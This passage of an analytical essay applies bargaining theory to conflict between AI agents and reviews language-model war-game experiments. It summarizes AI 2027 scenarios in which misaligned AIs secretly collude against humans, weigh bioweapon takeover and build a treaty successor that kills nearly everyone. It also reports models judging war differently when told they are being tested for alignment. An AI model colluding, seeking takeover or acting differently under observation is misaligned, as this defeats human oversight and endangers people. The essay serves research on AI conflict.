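Agents that expect a failed negotiation to do less damage may demand more, just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. In the model where each agent can lock in a demand for 60, suppose a fallback halves each side's loss from a clash, from 25 to 12.5. If the agents take this into account, each locks in its demand 80 percent of the time instead of 40 percent.

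| | Chance of a clash | Total cost of a clash | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 16% | 50 | 8 |
| Fallback, and agents demand more | 64% | 25 | 16 |
| Fallback, and demands stay the same | 16% | 25 | 4 |

A fallback that only reduces the damage can therefore double the expected loss. A fallback that removed all the damage, such as a simulated war that used no resources, would avoid this problem because a clash would waste nothing.

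The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that this could happen, but replies that agents will take part only if doing so does not lead their rivals to demand more. It considers two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its rival had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its rival would not take part.

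Participation independence is easier to satisfy than foreknowledge independence, but it does not rule out the case in the second row of the table. An agent that expects a fallback could raise its demand to 60 before it knows whether its rival will take part, and keep it there either way. This violates foreknowledge independence if the agent would have demanded only 50 without that expectation. Foreknowledge independence would keep the loss at 4, but the group says the precise argument for requiring it is unclear.

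Surrogate goals are a partial solution if the agent adopts them before making any other commitments. Its successor then cares about the surrogate and sets the demands itself, so failure is no less bad for it than before. If the original agent sets the demands first, it can be reckless because it knows that the threats will target something it doesn't value.

### The deal in *AI 2027*

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, the American AI system Agent-5 and its Chinese rival DeepCent-2 secretly have goals that conflict with those of their makers. They agree to support each other against humans while both countries build drones, missiles and interceptors. In 2029 they propose a treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The two governments believe Consensus-1 will serve their people, but it serves the two AIs it replaced and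 later kills nearly everyone.

The scenario gives one reason for the deal, that the AIs "didn't want to have to fight each other", but doesn't estimate how much they would lose in a war. Their weapons suggest that a war would be destructive. But the prize is the solar system and beyond, and to a patient agent, every data center on Earth would be a tiny share of that. The deal therefore makes sense only if the AIs would lose even less by making and keeping it than by fighting.

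*AI 2027* assumes that it would be. By then, AI systems can reliably give a successor the goals they choose, so they can also build one that obeys a treaty. The two sides replace their chips in stages while monitoring each other. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own machines that now run the new system, as well as all of its rival's. For two equal sides with a fraction r of their machines replaced, the side that breaks the deal has 1 − r against 1 + r. If its chance of winning equals its share of the total, that chance is

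(1 − r)/2,

which is 35 percent when r is 0.3 and 5 percent when r is 0.9. At the very beginning, though, the new system controls too little to deter a surprise attack, so the two sides must already be able to keep the peace without it.

Gatlen argues in *AI 2027 Response* that the agreement is implausible because the two systems are so unequal in power and would struggle to negotiate. In the bargaining model, unequal power alone would not prevent a deal, but it would leave DeepCent-2 with a small share. The difficulty of negotiating is a more serious objection because it adds directly to M.

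In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, enforcement requires giving up much more. Three AI systems agree to divide the universe and to build a Consensus-1 that runs on special chips. Making enough of these chips takes nearly a year. Until the first ones arrive, inspectors enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the shutdown stays at that level for four months and capacity then returns steadily over the next eight, the world loses 0.6 of a year's AI computing.

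In the earlier estimate for a physical fight, losing half the machines for six months eliminated a quarter of a year's computing, and losing them for two years eliminated a full year's. If lost computing were all that mattered, this deal would be worth making only to avoid the two-year loss.

In the follow-up scenario, a fight would risk human lives as well as computing. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have access to biological weapons but estimate only a 10 percent chance of a successful takeover. They still get three quarters of space in the deal. Elara-3, which serves the United States, settles for the remaining quarter because it dislikes risk and wants to prevent human deaths. If Elara-3 had a 90 percent chance of keeping everything without a deal, the basic model implies that it valued avoiding the fight at more than 65 percent of the stake.

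## Whether present AI models respond to the cost of fighting

Bargaining theory assumes that agents compare a settlement with what they would get by fighting. Researchers have tested language models, which power chatbots and most current AI agents, in simulated wars and negotiations. Few of these experiments were designed to test the theory, and in some of them the rules attach no losses to fighting.

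### Age of LLM

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a strategy game in which two language models each try to destroy the other's base. They play on a small board, build mines, tanks and drones, and see only what is near their own units and buildings. A model can win with tanks or with a nuclear bomb, which requires a silo, 25 units of uranium and the location of the enemy base. Each side's uranium stock is secret. If both launch in the same turn, both lose.

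The models can also make three kinds of offer. Peace ends the match as a draw, a ceasefire stops ordinary attacks for three turns, and an ultimatum demands surrender by a certain turn.

Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, played 54 matches. They sent each other 1,804 messages but accepted only 1 of 14 peace proposals, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums. This looks like a strong taste for fighting until one checks the scoring:

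| Outcome | Points for the two sides | Total | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory by bomb or tanks | 3 and 0 | 3 | 50 |
| Accepted ultimatum | 3 and 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Peace | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mutual destruction | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

A victory is worth 3 points in total and peace is worth 2, so fighting destroys nothing and C is negative. A side whose chance of winning is q expects 3q points from fighting and gets 1 from peace, so it gains by refusing peace whenever q is above one third. Two evenly matched sides expect 1.5 points each from fighting, so there is no bargaining range. Both could gain from peace only if each had less than a one in three chance of winning, which would require more than a one in three chance of mutual destruction. Mutual destruction never happened in the 54 matches.

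A model that weighed costs correctly would therefore usually refuse peace, and Ricci interprets the refusals in much the same way. The prompt also encouraged refusal, because it opened with the two ways to win and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw.

The other refusals are also weak evidence that models ignore the cost of fighting. A ceasefire still allows a nuclear launch, though the launch requires more uranium, so accepting one gives the rival three quiet turns to finish its bomb. Surrendering to an ultimatum earns half a point, so it is worthwhile only for a side with less than a one in six chance of winning. Each side's uranium was secret, so a side that was about to lose often couldn't know it. Models also lost track of things they could have known. About 58 percent of the 295 moves that the game rejected came from errors such as giving orders to units that no longer existed.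 Some models may have refused because they overestimated their strength.

In the one match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have the 25 units of uranium needed for a bomb, though it had 24, and threatened to launch unless GLM 5.2 accepted a draw. GLM 5.2 had 11 units and accepted, as a side that expects to lose should. The offer is harder to explain, because DeepSeek needed only one more unit and a draw was probably worth less to it than playing on.

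### Simulated crises

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier war game in which language models chose from 27 preset actions over 14 simulated days, and none of the models de-escalated.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

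The rules again explain part of this. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory from the other in proportion to how much more aggressive its action was. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a side that gained enough territory won regardless of its losses. The two sides could not end the game by agreeing to divide the territory. Because a concession mostly gave territory to the rival, the absence of concessions is weak evidence that the models ignored the cost of fighting.

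GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. A side about to lose for good risks little by escalating, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to costs as the game counted them. Payne suggests that training made the model reluctant to escalate but that time pressure could overcome this. However, only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed.

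The prompts also gave the leaders personalities. One leader was unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of high risks, so it is less surprising that Gemini called its unpredictability a tool when playing that role. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in both.

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated the dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games, with eight models playing six parties. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination reduced escalation almost to its usual level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9 percent of the usable games. Leaving Greenland with Denmark can also be peaceful, so this figure is not the rate of successful settlement.

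A simpler game by Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, resembles the first-strike problem. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), each agent chooses in every period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best result for an agent is to attack a passive rival, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being attacked while passive. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini played 320 games in four versions:

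| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages, unknown length | 42.5% |

In the first version of the game, GPT-5 games ended in an attack 19 times out of 20, and Sonnet games never did. Once the agents knew when the game would end, all the Sonnet games ended in an attack too. Standard theory predicts this, because an agent in the last period has no future peace to protect, so it will attack. Its rival then has no reason to wait in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the start. The models therefore respond to incentives. But the prompt only ranked the outcomes without giving them values, so the game cannot show how costly a mutual attack would have to be to deter the agents.

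### Experiments that vary the cost

In *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), GPT-4o-mini played a leader deciding whether to invade another country and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. The experiment varied seven factors, including expected deaths and economic losses, and ran every combination 100 times in each of five scenarios, producing 64,000 answers. A high chance of victory (at least 70 percent rather than at most 30) raised the score by about 23 points, and high domestic support raised it by about 26. Military deaths, civilian deaths, economic losses and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points.

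GPT-4o-mini may have given costs enough weight despite these numbers. In the basic bargaining model, raising the chance of victory by 40 percentage points is worth 40 percent of the stake. The economic loss rose only from at most 2 percent of GDP to at least 5 percent, which could be small compared with what a successful invasion would gain. If the thresholds are taken literally, GPT-4o-mini treated each added cost as equivalent to a drop of about 9 to 18 percentage points in its chance of victory.

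A follow-up, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), covered 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model judged all 32 combinations of five factors ten times, with and without the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", for a total of 12,800 judgments. The table shows how much each factor changed a model's answers when it went from low to high, in standard deviations:

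| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Civilian deaths | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military deaths | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

Higher costs made the models less willing to start a war, as the theory requires. But the extra sentence lowered their average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 and almost removed the effect of economic cost, the factor most similar to a digital agent's loss of hardware. A model that recognizes a test may therefore seem less sensitive to such losses than it would be outside a test.

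Neither experiment offered a settlement or included a rival that could respond. The follow-up also described each cost only as "low" or "high", so it cannot show whether a loss of 20 percent deters a model more than a loss of 2 percent.

### Deals that beat the alternative

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group, and each was told to get the best payoff for its own group. One copy proposed a plan and all three voted on it. If any of them voted no, every group received a fixed fallback payoff. The copies could therefore compare a deal with this payoff, which plays the same role as the value of fighting in the bargaining model.

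The voters behaved as the theory predicts. They approved all 37 plans that left every group better off than the fallback. In the other 83 cases, the representative of the group that would have lost points always voted no.

The proposers did much worse. They saw everyone's payoffs and a reminder that they needed three yes votes, yet only 6 of 60 proposals benefited every group. Choosing at random would have produced about 30. When the prompt also told the proposer how many groups each plan would help, the number rose to 31. The models could recognize a bad deal for themselves, but without that help they often failed to offer a deal that others would accept. This cause of failure differs from private information and broken promises, since the proposers had all the facts they needed. A low cost of fighting would make such mistakes less harmful but not necessarily rarer.

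### What these games can show about real conflict

In all these experiments, the stakes exist only in the prompt. A model loses no computing power when its imaginary country is destroyed. In Age of LLM, it doesn't retain its earlier plans, because each turn is a new request that includes the board, the last turn's results and the record of messages. A digital agent with a lasting goal, by contrast, would have to weigh a fight against years of work it could otherwise do.

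Models may also treat the task as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. All nine took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game over a fictional resource called "oranium". In that game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and it wins by launching them.

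Small changes in a prompt can have effects that its author didn't intend. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents had instructions to care about their own survival and reproduction, with no mention of attacking similar agents. One agent still attacked another of its own type, reasoning that the other was the most dangerous competitor. Behavior also varies between models. When agents competed for energy in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o often shared it and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini seldom shared.

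A model may give different answers to the same prompt. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. In the scenarios about escalation, all five runs of a prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. An agent this inconsistent could start a war that its usual answer would have avoided, especially if it faced many disputes. Seven of the eight models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea.

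League and Dawson ran their own war game with AI players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), and they say nobody knows what causes AI models to escalate. Matlin argues in *Position* (2026) that such games can expose failures but cannot establish that a model is safe to use in real decisions.

The experiments set the stakes through instructions, but people also give present AI agents their goals that way, so the results are relevant to those agents. An operator who told an agent to win, and scored it as Age of LLM does, would be rewarding it for refusing peace. The experiments are much weaker evidence about agents that have their own goals and could lose hardware they need.

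### A direct test

No published experiment seems to vary the cost of fighting between two language models that can also make a deal. The simplest one would repeat Age of LLM with a draw worth 2 points instead of 1, and tell the models so. Peace would then give the two sides 4 points in total, and a side would gain by accepting it unless its chance of winning was above two thirds. If the models refused peace as often as before, that would be evidence that they ignore the cost of fighting.

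A more exact test would have two models bargain over 100 units. If they failed to agree, a random draw would pick the winner and each side would pay half of C. The experimenter would change only C, in three versions of the game. In the first, both sides know that A wins with probability 0.6. In the second, A knows only that its chance is between 0.4 and 0.8, and it makes a single demand. In the third, either side can attack without warning, which gives it a 60 percent chance of winning instead of the 40 percent it has if it is attacked first. For risk-neutral agents, the theory predicts:

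| C | Known odds | Uncertain odds | Surprise attacks possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (a bonus for fighting) | fight | always fight | no deal holds |
| 1 | settle | fight 97.5% of the time | no deal holds |
| 10 | settle | fight 75% of the time | no deal holds |
| 30 | settle | fight 25% of the time | a deal can hold |
| 40 | settle | never fight | a deal can hold |

The first row separates models that respond to costs from models that training has made peaceful, which would settle even when fighting had the higher payoff. Half the games should use neutral words such as "draw" and "fee" instead of "war" and "losses", to check that the models respond to the numbers. The experimenter should also multiply all the payoffs by the same factor in some games, as *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) did in a prisoner's dilemma. This leaves C unchanged as a share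 of the stake, so it should not change how often the models fight.

About 60 games in each condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the rate of fighting from 50 to 25 percent. The 15 conditions in the table would require 900 games per model, or 8,100 for nine models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, so a test of this size is practical.

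The agents could also play for something they would keep. For example, each could have a weeks-long programming project and bargain over the computing time it needs to finish. A fight would use up some of that time, and the loser would continue its project with whatever it had left.
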